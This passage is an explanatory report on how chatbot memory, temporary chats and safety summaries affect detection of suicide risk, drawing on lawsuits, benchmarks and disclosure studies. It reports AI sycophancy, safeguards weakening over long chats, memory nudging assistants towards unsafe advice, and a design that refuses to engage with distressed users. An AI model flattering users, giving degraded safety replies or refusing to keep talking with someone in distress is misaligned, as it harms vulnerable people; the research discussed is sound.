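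Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times and that a full reading of his chats shows it did not cause his death. OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. The family and OpenAI both rely on chats in which he disclosed suicidal thoughts, but they disagree about how ChatGPT responded.

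Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died by suicide in July 2025. In Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), her mother alleges that Alice first asked ChatGPT how to deal with suicidal thoughts in March 2024. By the complaint's own account, ChatGPT answered well then, suggesting a trusted person, a crisis line, therapy and a safety plan. Alice allegedly disclosed thoughts of self-harm or suicide again in January, April, June and July 2025.

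Her mother alleges that ChatGPT's memory, again left on by default, stored these thoughts, and that OpenAI used that memory to keep her engaged rather than protect her. Futurism reports more than a dozen alleged disclosures of suicidal thoughts in the months before her death. The conversations allegedly never reached a human reviewer, though ChatGPT sometimes suggested helplines.

The alleged disclosures span 16 months, far longer than the 30 days OpenAI ordinarily keeps a deleted chat. A pattern that develops this slowly can survive only in what the user doesn't delete or in a separate safety record. In both complaints, though, the history survived but was not used. The courts will have to decide whether failing to use it was a legal wrong.

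The calculation therefore also needs the chance that a system recognises the surviving signs and the chance that it then responds usefully. Multiplying these by the chance that enough signs survive gives the chance that a warning leads to help. If any of the three is close to zero, improving the others achieves very little.

In another example with invented numbers, a provider's system recognises half of the patterns it could see and responds usefully to a fifth of those. With a full history, 10% of warnings lead to help. If users hide each conversation with a probability of one quarter, as in the first example, the figure falls to about 7.4%, so resets deprive fewer than three people in a hundred of help they would have received. If the provider improves its responses so that four fifths are useful, a full history leads to help in 40% of cases and a partly hidden one in about 30%. The same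 resets then deprive more than ten people in a hundred of help.

A reset does more damage when the provider is better at using the history the user hides. Temporary chats cause few of the missed warnings at a company that ignores histories anyway, but they are a greater concern for one that has built a good system for using them.

### When the history makes the reply worse

All of this assumes that more history leads to a better reply, but old information can also lead an assistant to underestimate the risk. Suppose Colin had written on day 10 that he'd slept well and felt better, and the assistant had saved a note that his low mood came from poor sleep and had passed. On day 20, that note would make the question about the car look safer than it would with no history.

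*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests for this kind of error. In one mental health example, a user with a two-year record of anxiety now sleeps little without feeling tired, talks very fast and then crashes. The user asks to build on their existing coping strategies, and the assistant agrees, treating the old label as a settled diagnosis even though the symptoms have changed.

In another example, a user has woken up feeling heavy and unmotivated for six weeks, and mentions a friend whose similar trouble went away on its own. The assistant recommends small daily wins and watching for improvement for another week or two. Xie and colleagues describe the error as using earlier reassuring answers to play down current symptoms, which delays recognition that someone is getting worse.

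The benchmark has 108 questions of this type across seven areas, including health, money and food safety. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to about 27% of them in the first round without memory and 67% with it. For Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, the figures were about 51% and 85%.

Those increases are large, but the researchers used another AI model to write memories that would push the assistant towards a bad answer. Some memories were accurate except for a missing caution, and several often contained the same poor advice. The results therefore show that memory can lead the assistant to a bad answer, but give little indication of how often this happens to ordinary users. They also combine all seven areas, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

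When the researchers gave Gemini tools to correct misleading memories and search the web, its rate of unsafe answers in the first round fell to 19%, lower than with no memory. Web search may account for part of the difference, since the version without memory didn't have it. Even so, a user with an outdated label in memory may be better off correcting it than erasing their history, if the product allows it.

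An assistant may also become too agreeable as it learns more about a user. Min and colleagues cite other research in which models flattered or went along with users more when given more context. If a user has delusions, memory could store a false belief as a fact, and each new chat would begin by accepting it. Akpinar and colleagues examined delusion-linked chats, but their analysis followed replies only within individual conversations, so it does not settle whether this happens.

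Long conversations create a different problem. Edelson PC quotes an August 2025 post in which OpenAI wrote that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The lawyers also cite OpenAI's test results for GPT-4o, the model Raine used. On their reading, it passed 100% of single-prompt tests on self-harm instructions, but only 73.5% of tests with several turns.

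A fresh chat could therefore be safer than the five-hundredth message of an old one. An ordinary new chat provides this benefit without making the chatbot forget the user, because it clears the long conversation but leaves memory and past chats available.

### Measuring how often people at risk hide a conversation

The hiding rates of one quarter and one half are guesses. Neither the researchers nor the families' lawyers give a figure for how often people at risk use temporary chats or delete what they have disclosed, and the companies' announcements of these features don't include one.

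The lawsuits can't supply the missing rate, because the families could describe these conversations only after finding them. Carrier's mother discovered the chats after her daughter died, and the Raines searched their son's devices. If someone had used only temporary chats, the family might have had nothing to find and no reason to sue. Donated histories have a similar gap, because the donors in Min and colleagues' study could normally share only the chats they had kept.

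Providers are in the best position to measure hiding. Within the retention window, OpenAI or Anthropic could run the same detector over ordinary, temporary and deleted chats and publish only totals. The most useful comparison would be between how often users delete chats that contain a sign of suicide or self-harm and how often they delete other chats. If users deleted 20% of the first group and 5% of the second (again, invented numbers), they would be four times as likely to delete a chat that contained such a sign. For temporary chats, providers could compare the share that contain such a sign with the share of ordinary chats that do.

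The detector would make mistakes; the best one that Akpinar and colleagues built missed, on average, about a quarter of the cases it should have found when tested against human labels. Such misses would make the totals too low, but the comparison could still be sound if the detector missed a similar proportion of cases in hidden and visible chats. Akpinar and colleagues looked for signs in the chatbot's replies, and a provider could do the same to limit the intrusion, counting replies that offered a crisis line without classifying users' messages.

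Totals would not measure how often a hidden chat completed a pattern. That would require linking a person's hidden chats to their visible ones, which the person tried to prevent. Researchers could do this with volunteers, perhaps recruited through clinics, who agreed to share copies of their temporary and deleted chats for a few months. People who agree probably hide less than people who refuse, so the result would be an underestimate.

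Interviews with people who have recovered from a crisis could show why they chose a temporary chat or deleted a conversation. The interviews would leave out everyone who died, and memories of a crisis are often unreliable. For Meta's Incognito Chat, interviews and volunteers may be the only options, because Meta says it has no copies of the chats to count.

Measuring what the missing conversation would have contributed is easier. Researchers could repeat the simulations by Min and colleagues and add a version that is identical except that the assistant's memory lacks the crisis session. They could then compare its replies with those of an assistant that remembers the crisis to see how much the history helps, how often it makes no difference and how often it makes the reply worse. The hiding rate would still have to come from real people, because in a simulation the researchers decide what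 the user hides.

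## Weighing what users gain from a chat that is forgotten

The estimates so far assume that Colin would have written his day-9 message whether or not it was kept. If he had expected the remark to stay on his account and change how the assistant treated him, he might have asked only about sleep. Users could therefore disclose less to a provider that keeps everything they disclose.

The main safety argument for resets depends on the claim that people disclose more when they expect confidentiality. Researchers were testing that claim with doctors' patients long before chatbots existed.

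### Promises of confidentiality from a doctor

*Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (Ford and colleagues, 1997) reports a randomised trial with 562 pupils at three high schools in suburban California. Each pupil listened to a recording of an appointment in which the doctor promised unconditional confidentiality, promised confidentiality with conditions, or didn't mention confidentiality. The pupils filled in an anonymous questionnaire about how they would behave with this doctor.

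Of the pupils who heard either promise, 46.5% were willing to disclose sensitive information about sexuality, substance use and mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard neither. The promises had a larger effect on willingness to seek care in future, which rose from 53% to 67%. Of the pupils promised unconditional confidentiality, 72% would return to the doctor, compared with 62% of those whose promise came with conditions.

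A chatbot company that keeps chats for safety purposes can honestly promise only conditional confidentiality. The ten-point difference was in return visits, which suggests a risk that people will stop coming at all. Even with a promise of confidentiality, more than half of the pupils were unwilling to disclose, so such a promise seems to change the behaviour of only a minority.

The pupils also heard a tape and then predicted what they would do, and nobody checked what they later told a real doctor. An earlier survey of high school students, *Confidentiality in health care* (1993), has the same limitation. Among students with a regular source of care, 86% would see their usual doctor about a physical illness, but only 57% would do so for questions about pregnancy, AIDS or substance abuse that they wanted to keep private.

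### Talking to a computer when nobody seems to be watching

In 2014, Gale Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California tested whether people are more open with a machine. They recruited 239 adults for a simulated clinic interview, according to Hatmaker, in *Study shows you’re more honest with a virtual doctor*. Everyone spoke to a computer-generated interviewer, but the researchers told some participants that a person controlled it and the others that it was fully automated. Those who believed it was automated were less afraid to disclose things about themselves and did less to manage the impression they made, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Dr. Gale Lucas’s Human-AI Interaction Research Featured in Fast Company*.

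A companion paper, *It's only a computer*, describes an experiment that separately varied whether a person was operating the interviewer and whether participants believed one was. Participants' willingness to disclose depended on what they believed. Whether a person was really operating the interviewer affected only how usable they found it.

If the same is true of chatbots, deleting a chat will lead users to disclose more only if they believe the company has deleted it. A company that lets users wrongly believe this might get the same extra disclosures, but it would be deceiving people about some of the most sensitive things they write.

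The experiments varied who seemed to be watching, not what happened to the record afterwards, so they support limiting human review of chats better than they support deleting them. Someone may not mind a stored copy as long as no person is reading along. One participant in *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, a study of adolescents who self-injure, found AI almost easier to open up to "because you know it's not human".

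### What people hold back from chatbots

Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. They left the word "privacy" out of the recruitment materials to avoid attracting people already worried about it.

Ten participants withheld or disguised personal details, or took technical precautions, and said this made them far more comfortable talking about their feelings. Thirteen worried about their chats reaching employers, insurers or other third parties. Nine wanted chatbots to recognise when a conversation was about mental health and offer a privacy prompt or a temporary chat.

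However, eleven of the 21 participants took no precautions. Some trusted the company, and five thought protecting themselves was pointless. Seven participants wrongly believed that US health privacy law covered their chats, and 17 had only a vague idea of how companies stored them. Shorter retention would not make these people more open unless they knew about it. They are also the most likely to disclose something while mistaken about who can see it.

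*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein et al., 2026) surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. The most common reason for turning to AI, chosen by 62%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. About 21% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One of them was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's, and nobody would have been there to watch him if the participant was admitted to hospital.

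When participants named their most important reason, 49% gave one that involved other people, such as burdening them or being judged, and only 6% gave distrust or fear of the care system. This weakens the case for forgetting, because users can still avoid worrying a friend by talking to a chatbot that remembers, and for many of them that would be its main advantage.

But it could be serious if even a small group of users stopped confiding in chatbots. In a nationally representative US survey, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, 19.2% of adolescents and young adults had used a chatbot for mental health advice, and most of those users had told nobody about it. If one of them stopped confiding in the chatbot, nobody else might know they had been looking for help.

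### When an honest answer brings a phone call

*Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Knorr and Ammerman, 2025) provides the closest evidence on how people behave when a safety system monitors them. The study followed adults who had thought about killing themselves in the previous six months. For 30 days, participants answered three short surveys a day on their phones. If someone reported active suicidal thoughts of at least moderate intensity, a researcher tried to call them within 12 hours.

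Afterwards, 81 participants remembered having suicidal thoughts while answering the surveys. Of these, 48 (59%) admitted hiding or understating the thoughts at least once. Among those who had considered doing so, between 70% and 80% said they didn't want the researchers to contact them. At least half feared a visit from the emergency services, and about a third feared being sent to hospital against their will.

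The researchers had told participants beforehand that a survey answer alone would not bring the emergency services, and they never sent the police to anyone or had anyone hospitalised during the study. Many participants were afraid anyway, so a careful explanation in a chatbot's help pages may not reassure people much either.

The calls seem to have helped a little. After someone reported unusually strong suicidal thoughts, their next score was on average 0.27 points lower, on a scale from 4 to 20, if a call took place. Knorr and Ammerman had no comparison group without calls, so they can't say how many participants would have hidden their thoughts anyway. Of the 43 who suggested improvements, 23 said they would be fully comfortable reporting suicidal thoughts only if the team dropped certain safety procedures or made them optional. Three said knowing the team would check in had made them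 more comfortable.

These participants mostly feared that other people would intervene. The young adults in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* had similar fears. One student was reluctant to be honest with a university counsellor because they didn't know the state's reporting laws. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) quotes a bereaved woman who believes ChatGPT saved her life, partly because she could say she was suicidal without anyone calling the police.

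A stored note that only makes the chatbot's next reply more careful is very different from one that could send police to the user's home. Users may not know which kind a company keeps, and if it says only that it retains chats "for safety", they may assume the worst.

### How anonymous crisis lines handle records and repeat callers

For decades, crisis lines have had to decide how much information to keep about callers. According to the *Privacy Statement* of Samaritans, a charity that runs a helpline in the UK and Ireland, the volunteers who listen to callers cannot see their contact details. The charity's central systems mask phone numbers and email addresses, and staff unmask them only through a documented process, for example after a police request. Samaritans does not record calls, and it deletes emails and online chats 30 days after the person's last contact.

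Volunteers at Inner South West London Samaritans shred any notes as soon as a call ends, according to the branch's *Privacy Statement*. Someone who rings twice in a week will therefore normally have to start again with a new listener. Volunteers who are worried about a caller can offer extra support, with arranged calls and a record that keeps each listener up to date. The branch suggests this for people who find it hard to go over previous conversations, but it is temporary and the caller must agree to it.

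Samaritans monitors how often people get in touch without asking for their agreement. Its systems count contacts from each masked number, address or device, and a high count can automatically trigger limits on access. The charity can therefore recognise a frequent caller without any volunteer knowing who the caller is.

This anonymity limits what Samaritans can do in an emergency. Samaritans may tell someone else what a caller has said if, for example, the caller cannot make decisions about their own safety, but it warns that it can help in this way only if it has information that identifies the caller. Bristol Mind's helpline, by contrast, blocks calls from anonymous numbers because it sometimes needs to identify a caller, according to its *Mindline Confidentiality*.

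The US national crisis line, 988, goes further. 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2023) requires counsellors to request emergency services, with or without the person's consent, if an attempt is under way or if someone at imminent risk still can't or won't act to stay safe after counsellors have tried less invasive steps. 988 Lifeline (2024) justifies this by its primary mission of preventing suicide among people who use the service.

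These interventions are rare overall. CBS News reports that about 2% of nearly two million calls led to the dispatch of emergency services. But among callers whom counsellors judged at imminent risk, a quarter received emergency services without their consent and another quarter with it. Vibrant's *Imminent Risk Data White Paper* (2024) notes that crisis centres record dispatches in different ways, so these figures are uncertain.

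Less is known about how the policy affects what callers say. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) draws on the experiences of people who sought help and calls for an end to interventions without consent. Trans Lifeline is arguing for its own model, since its hotline involves the police or emergency services only if the caller explicitly agrees. One of Knorr and Ammerman's participants said that reminders about 988 discouraged completely truthful answers, because of "strong negative experiences". Such accounts show that some people are put off, but not how many. The 2% figure doesn't show this either, because people who never call don't appear in the call data.

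### Who is at risk if a disclosure survives

For someone who shares a phone or a password with an abusive partner, the main danger is what the partner can see on the screen. A temporary chat or a deletion removes that evidence immediately, but a hidden safety record could still expose her. If her partner used her account to ask about bus times and the assistant, trying to be careful, asked how she had been since the night she wrote about leaving, it would reveal her secret.

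An immigration officer who inspects an unlocked phone could also read the chat history, and a visa applicant might reasonably worry about how the officer would interpret a conversation about a breakdown. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, a study of 18 US users by Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), one participant said that anyone could learn their deepest fears and insecurities by logging in and reading their questions.

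Vecchione and colleagues point out that chatbot conversations can be subpoenaed and lack the legal confidentiality that covers what people tell a licensed clinician. If a parent in a custody dispute had deleted a chat about suicidal thoughts, it could still be subpoenaed until the provider erased its copy.

Employers can sometimes read even private chats on work accounts, but outside work accounts the danger from employers and insurers is harder to judge. In interviews by Kwesi and colleagues, one person worried that her chats could hurt her in job applications, and another feared being refused a loan or a job. The interviews do not document a case in which either happened, but such fears can still make someone say less.

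A stored record can harm people who have recovered even if no outsider sees it. Suppose Colin is well two years later, has a new baby and asks how to get more sleep. If the assistant responds by asking whether he is safe, it is treating him as he was on day 9. He might find this kind, or he might find it humiliating and stop using the assistant for anything personal. A reset lets him choose whether the assistant takes that history into account. Whether he also has a legal right to have the record erased is a separate question.

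The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues suggests that many people who have had suicidal thoughts would prefer a chatbot that intervenes less. Participants ranked six possible replies to someone who discloses suicidal thoughts. Those who had not had such thoughts in the past year clearly favoured replies that gave crisis resources or passed the person to a human. This preference was less than half as strong among those who had, and it almost disappeared among those with two or more markers of risk.

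### Disclosure helps only if the reply is good

If people confide more in a chatbot that gives bad advice, they may end up worse off. About 75% of participants in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey found their conversations helpful often or very often. But 54% had experienced the AI encouraging or normalising something harmful, discouraging them from talking to other people, or reinforcing an unfounded belief.

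This was more common among people at greater risk. It affected 67% of those with active suicidal thoughts and 19 of the 21 people who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital in the past year. The survey relied on people's own reports, and it can't show whether the chatbots made anyone more ill. Still, a promise to forget could persuade the most vulnerable people to confide in chatbots, even though this group reported the worst treatment by them.

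Forgetting can also make the reply worse. One participant wrote that ChatGPT often forgot what they had told it, and that they felt worse afterwards. Another complained that the chatbot repeated its previous answers instead of continuing the conversation. Participants who received more generic or repetitive replies tended to report worse outcomes.

### The break-even point

A calculation with invented numbers can combine the two effects. Suppose 1,000 people are at risk and 500 of them say so to an assistant that forgets each conversation. If its replies help 30% of those 500, it helps 150 people.

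Suppose the assistant keeps the context, and this raises the proportion of people it helps to 40%, including any help it gives in later chats. It would then help the same 150 people if only 375 disclosed. Keeping context therefore helps more people only if it deters fewer than a quarter of those who would otherwise have disclosed.

In general, the break-even number of disclosures is the original 500 multiplied by the success rate without context and divided by the success rate with it. The more context improves the replies, the more disclosures the provider can lose and still break even.

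| People helped, as a share of those who disclose, when the assistant keeps context | Disclosures needed to help 150 people | Share of the original 500 disclosures it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 455 | 9% |
| 36% | 417 | 17% |
| 40% | 375 | 25% |
| 60% | 250 | 50% |

Ford and colleagues' trial gives a rough idea of how many disclosures might be lost. Pupils who were not promised confidentiality were about 16% less likely to be willing to disclose than pupils who were. If keeping context deterred chatbot users to the same degree, it would have to raise the success rate from 30% to about 36% to make up for the lost disclosures. That seems achievable for a provider that uses context well. But the trial measured teenagers' intentions towards a doctor, and a doctor who doesn't mention confidentiality may deter people less than a company that says it is keeping a record.

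Keeping context can also increase the total number of people helped while reducing the number helped among those in the greatest danger. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people are in the greatest danger, and half of these 200 and half of the other 800 would disclose to the forgetful assistant. When the assistant keeps context, 60 of the 200 disclose, along with 360 of the other 800. These 420 disclosures exceed the break-even point of 375, and the assistant helps 168 people instead of 150. However, it helps only 24 of the people in the greatest danger, compared with 30 when it forgets. Knorr and Ammerman's results make this pattern plausible, because participants whose answers had triggered a call were generally more likely to hide or understate their thoughts.

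Providers can keep context by default and offer a temporary chat for people who would otherwise say nothing. With the same success rates, each person who discloses only because the temporary chat exists gains a 30% chance of help. For each person who would have disclosed in an ordinary chat but uses the temporary one instead, the chance of help falls by 10 percentage points. The option therefore does more good than harm as long as fewer than three people switch for every one who would otherwise have said nothing.

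But if an assistant with context helped 60% of the people who disclosed to it, each person who switched to a temporary chat would be 30 percentage points less likely to be helped. To make up for that, temporary chats would have to lead to at least one new disclosure for every person who switched. They would lead to very few if users didn't believe the chats were really temporary.

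## Keeping a safety signal outside the user's memory

A provider could let Colin turn memory off, or open a temporary chat, and still carry one short warning forward from day 9. The assistant would have no information about his CV or his guitar, but the warning would give it a reason to be careful. ChatGPT does this with safety summaries, which OpenAI announced in May 2026.

Even when ordinary memory is on, it is a poor substitute for a separate safety signal. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer on how chatbots handle suicide risk, warns that memory can miss escalating risk.

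### How a warning reaches a later chat

When a conversation contains signs of suicide, self-harm or violence towards others, OpenAI may consider it high-risk. In these rare cases, a separate model trained for safety reasoning writes a short, factual note about whatever may matter later. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time.

In a later chat, ChatGPT uses the note only if it is relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to respond to such notes by calming the situation, withholding dangerous details or steering the user towards something safer. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to write a note, how much earlier conversation might be relevant and how long ChatGPT should take it into account. OpenAI has not published the resulting rules.

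According to OpenAI's help page on temporary chats, "Turning off memory and personalization features does not disable safety features." ChatGPT might therefore still have a note from day 9 even in an unpersonalised temporary chat on day 20.

It is less certain that anyone would have written a note. Colin's remark that he can't see anything getting better is worrying but vague. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to pick up subtle signs, yet it reserves the notes for rare, high-risk situations. It doesn't say whether a remark like his would qualify.

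*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes a research design similar to OpenAI's. One step picks out stored memories that could make a risky request look acceptable, and another writes a short safety reminder for the model that will answer. Because the reminder is drawn from the user's memories, a reset that removes them also removes the protection. The design also treats any hint of a self-destructive urge as a reason to refuse to engage. That may suit a request for dangerous information, but someone who has just admitted to such an urge needs the assistant to keep talking.

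### OpenAI's test results

OpenAI tested its changes on conversations simulating high-risk situations and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response. When the risk emerged across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and 52% in cases of harm to others. Within long single conversations, the improvements were 50% and 16%, respectively.

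OpenAI does not give the success rates before and after, so readers cannot work out how often ChatGPT still fails. A 39% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to about 28%, or from 70% to about 97%.

OpenAI had been more forthcoming the year before, when its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an update to GPT-5 had raised the share of compliant responses in difficult suicide and self-harm conversations from 77% to 91%. One could call that a gain of 14 percentage points, an 18% improvement or a 61% drop in failures. Readers can choose between these descriptions only if they have both rates, which "39%" alone doesn't give them.

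The notes may also account for only part of the improvement. OpenAI had retrained ChatGPT to recognise risk that builds up gradually, and it doesn't separate the effects of the training and the notes.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI gave the notes an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average is compatible with some serious errors. Assuming the scale starts at 1, about two thirds of the notes might have scored 4 and the rest 5, and most of the mistakes would then probably be small. But the average would be the same if about one in six notes scored 1 and the rest 5. A wrong date does little damage, but a note that attributes a friend's suicidal thoughts to the user could change how ChatGPT treats that user until the note expires.

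In everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes. This is reassuring for most people, who will never have a note. A harder test would be everyday chats with people who have a note but are no longer at risk, such as Colin asking about sleep after he has recovered. OpenAI reports no separate result for them.

Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* mentions two outside studies of ChatGPT's replies that found newer models safer, one involving City University of New York and King's College London and the other by the nonprofit lab Transluce. As reported, neither tested whether a warning in one chat improves the reply in another. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes a separate independent check in which testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts or self-harm on more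 than a dozen linked teen accounts and received no parental alerts.

OpenAI also doesn't say how long "a limited time" is, and users have no documented way to read or delete a note. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) does not mention safety summaries, though it lets the company keep some data for longer than usual for safety reasons.

OpenAI also doesn't explain whether deleting the day-9 chat would delete a note based on it, or whether a temporary chat can produce a note at all. If it can't, someone who used a temporary chat when they were most at risk would leave no warning for later chats, but if it can, many people who choose temporary chats would be surprised to learn that.

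### Five forms a warning could take

A summary is only one way to carry a warning forward. The table compares it with four others, using Colin's conversations.

| Design | What the record would contain | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | Every word of the earlier chats | A system can reread them when a new sign appears | A leak or a subpoena exposes everything |
| Summary | A dated sentence or two about day 9 | The assistant has a reason for caution as well as a warning | The note may be wrong or leave out signs that seemed minor |
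| Flag without content | "Self-harm, moderate", with a date | It reveals little about what Colin wrote | The assistant can't tell Colin from a novelist |
| Score | A number for each conversation | Several weak signs can add up | Scores from different versions of a detector may not be comparable |
| Signal on the user's device | A note or flag stored on Colin's phone | The provider need not keep a copy | Colin can lose it with the phone, and anyone who searches the phone may find it |

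Of these records, only full logs would let a system connect the job loss, the remark and the guitar on day 20 if none of them had seemed important at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic already keep copies of temporary and deleted chats for up to 30 days, so the obstacle is permission to use them rather than storage. Business customers have resisted even that much retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts the 30-day rule Anthropic had set for business users of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models with OpenAI's attempt to do without logs.

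OpenAI's alternative, Private Safety Processing, is a working example of a flag without content. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that automated systems look for patterns across a business's related requests while the text stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer controls. If the systems find a risk, OpenAI's staff receive its category and severity but none of the text. The customer receives the full alert, can investigate it and may share material with OpenAI to appeal.

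The system doesn't cover ordinary ChatGPT users, and it looks for misuse, not distress. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out that OpenAI announced the system without publishing the technical details, so outsiders couldn't verify that it finds patterns without anyone reading the prompts.

A flag with so little detail would work less well for Colin. A company investigating misuse can ask the customer what happened, but an assistant that finds "self-harm, moderate" on his account has to guess whether he was writing about himself, a friend or a character in a story. If it guesses wrong, it might ask a man who is worried about his brother whether he is thinking of suicide himself, or assume Colin is writing crime fiction.

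Storing the signal on his own device would give Colin the most control. Meta's Incognito Chat could in principle do this, since the phone already supplies the context. But the signal would not reach a laptop unless the user synchronised the two devices, and it could endanger someone whose partner inspects their phone.

People can also write such a record for themselves. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* points users to a safety plan tool from Koko, a nonprofit, where they list their warning signs, ways of coping and people they can contact. Koko receives nothing from Claude. A user who wanted an assistant to know this information could paste parts of the plan into a new chat. They would be consenting to share everything they pasted, but this would only work for people who had already made a plan.

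Of the five, a short summary seems best for someone in Colin's position. The provider can use it to distinguish him from a novelist without keeping the CV, the card or the rest of his late-night conversation. But a provider that relies on summaries has to write them before anyone knows which later question will matter, so it must judge well when to write one.

### Records built around broken rules

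Anthropic keeps some records far longer than the 30 days it allows for a deleted chat. If its automated systems flag a chat as violating its Usage Policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the scores from its safety classifiers for up to seven. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the same limits apply to business customers. Anthropic's earlier *Data input controls and audit* gave a seven-year retention period for scores in all products and did not restrict it to flagged chats.

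These periods make sense for someone who keeps trying to misuse the service. But Colin's remark on day 9 broke no rule, so a system that stores only violations would not keep it.

For other people the answer is less clear. An archived version of Anthropic's policy banned using its products to "facilitate or conceal any form of self-harm". Read literally, this could cover a woman who asks Claude how to hide her self-harm from her family. She needs help at least as much as Colin does, but the company could hold her chat for two years as evidence of a violation. According to its introduction, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* aims to prevent uses that create or contribute to real-world harm. That is sensible for a set of rules, but it is a poor basis for deciding who needs a gentler reply the following week.

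Anthropic has a separate way of detecting distress, which uses a classifier, a small AI model that sorts text into categories. According to Anthropic's post on users' well-being, the classifier scans active conversations and displays a banner with crisis resources. Using those resources has no consequences for the account. After a banner appears, another will not appear for about two hours.

That pause requires some record that the banner appeared, but neither the help page nor Anthropic's protocol for suicide and self-harm describes a signal that would make Claude more careful in a later chat. Anthropic's long-lasting records therefore concern violations, and the support it describes for people in distress ends with the conversation.

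A provider that keeps a warning about a user's distress should store it apart from its enforcement records, with a different name and expiry date. Otherwise an employee reviewing the account for a possible ban might see a suicidal remark next to a fraud report and treat both as misconduct.

### Choosing the trigger

The designer first has to decide how strong a sign of risk must be before the system records anything. Suppose that 1,500 of a million users (0.15%) are at risk. A detector with 80% sensitivity would flag 1,200 of them and miss 300. If its specificity is 99%, it would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people, so only about 11% of its alarms would be true.

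Reducing false alarms matters more here than catching a few more true cases, because people who are not at risk outnumber those who are by more than 600 to one.

| Rule | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detection, 99% specificity | 1,200 | 9,985 | 11% |
| One detection, 99.9% specificity | 1,200 | 999 | 55% |
| Two independent detections, 99% specificity each | 960 | 100 | 91% |

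The last row is too optimistic, because detections are not independent. For example, a nurse who studies suicide prevention may set off the detector every week. Repeated detections are still better evidence than a single one. Akpinar and colleagues reached a similar view of risky behaviour in chatbots' replies, concluding that a single detection is not enough evidence of psychological harm and that repeated or simultaneous ones reveal more.

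The figure of around 0.15% comes from an October 2025 post in which OpenAI estimated the share of users active in a given week who have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Colin would probably not have counted, since he never mentioned suicide. The estimate also leaves out people who are at risk and don't tell ChatGPT. OpenAI called it an initial analysis and warned that the number might change materially as its methods improved.

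OpenAI could not have arrived at 0.15% simply by counting the alarms of a detector that wrongly flags 1% of users, because such a detector would flag more than 1% of them in total. It must have used a more precise method or corrected for errors. The 99% in the example may therefore be too pessimistic for explicit statements, though it could easily be too optimistic for vague remarks like Colin's.

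OpenAI acknowledges the trade-off in a footnote and compares it to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental health support chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the automated results and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. A language model that the team used as a judge had flagged all six and five others in which the clinicians found neither.

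The judge was therefore right about more than 99% of the conversations without such content, but nearly half of its flags were wrong. Six cases are too few to show that it misses nothing, and its true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. If it made errors at the same rate among a million people, 1,500 of them at risk, it would raise about 8,400 false alarms, and only about 15% of its alarms would be true.

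The threshold can also depend on how many people are available to check alarms. The team ran the judge four times on each conversation in a sample of 10,000 from September 2025. Clinicians reviewed any conversation that the judge had flagged at least once and that Ash's own safety classifier had missed. Of these 276 conversations, 231 contained no suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The clinicians could not keep up with that many false alarms, so for the December sample the team required three flags out of four. The clinicians then had 68 conversations to review, of which 33 were false alarms.

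ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to Digital Trends. At the rates in the first example, a detector would produce about nine million false alarms among them, far too many for people to check, so most notes would have to take effect without human review. That is acceptable only if a false note does little harm.

A sensible trigger could save a note after a single explicit statement of suicidal intent, but would require a second sign on another day if the first was vague. The system would then need a record of the first sign. It could keep a low score for a few weeks, or reread the stored chats before the retention window closes. If it kept a score, Colin's remark on day 9 would add only to that score, and when he gave away his guitar on day 16, that might be enough to trigger a note.

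### What the note contains and when it expires

"User is suicidal" would be a bad note about Colin because it turns a remark into a diagnosis. A better note would record that on day 9 he wrote that he couldn't see anything getting better. It would also record that he was writing about himself and mentioned no plan. The assistant could then judge how much weight to give the remark.

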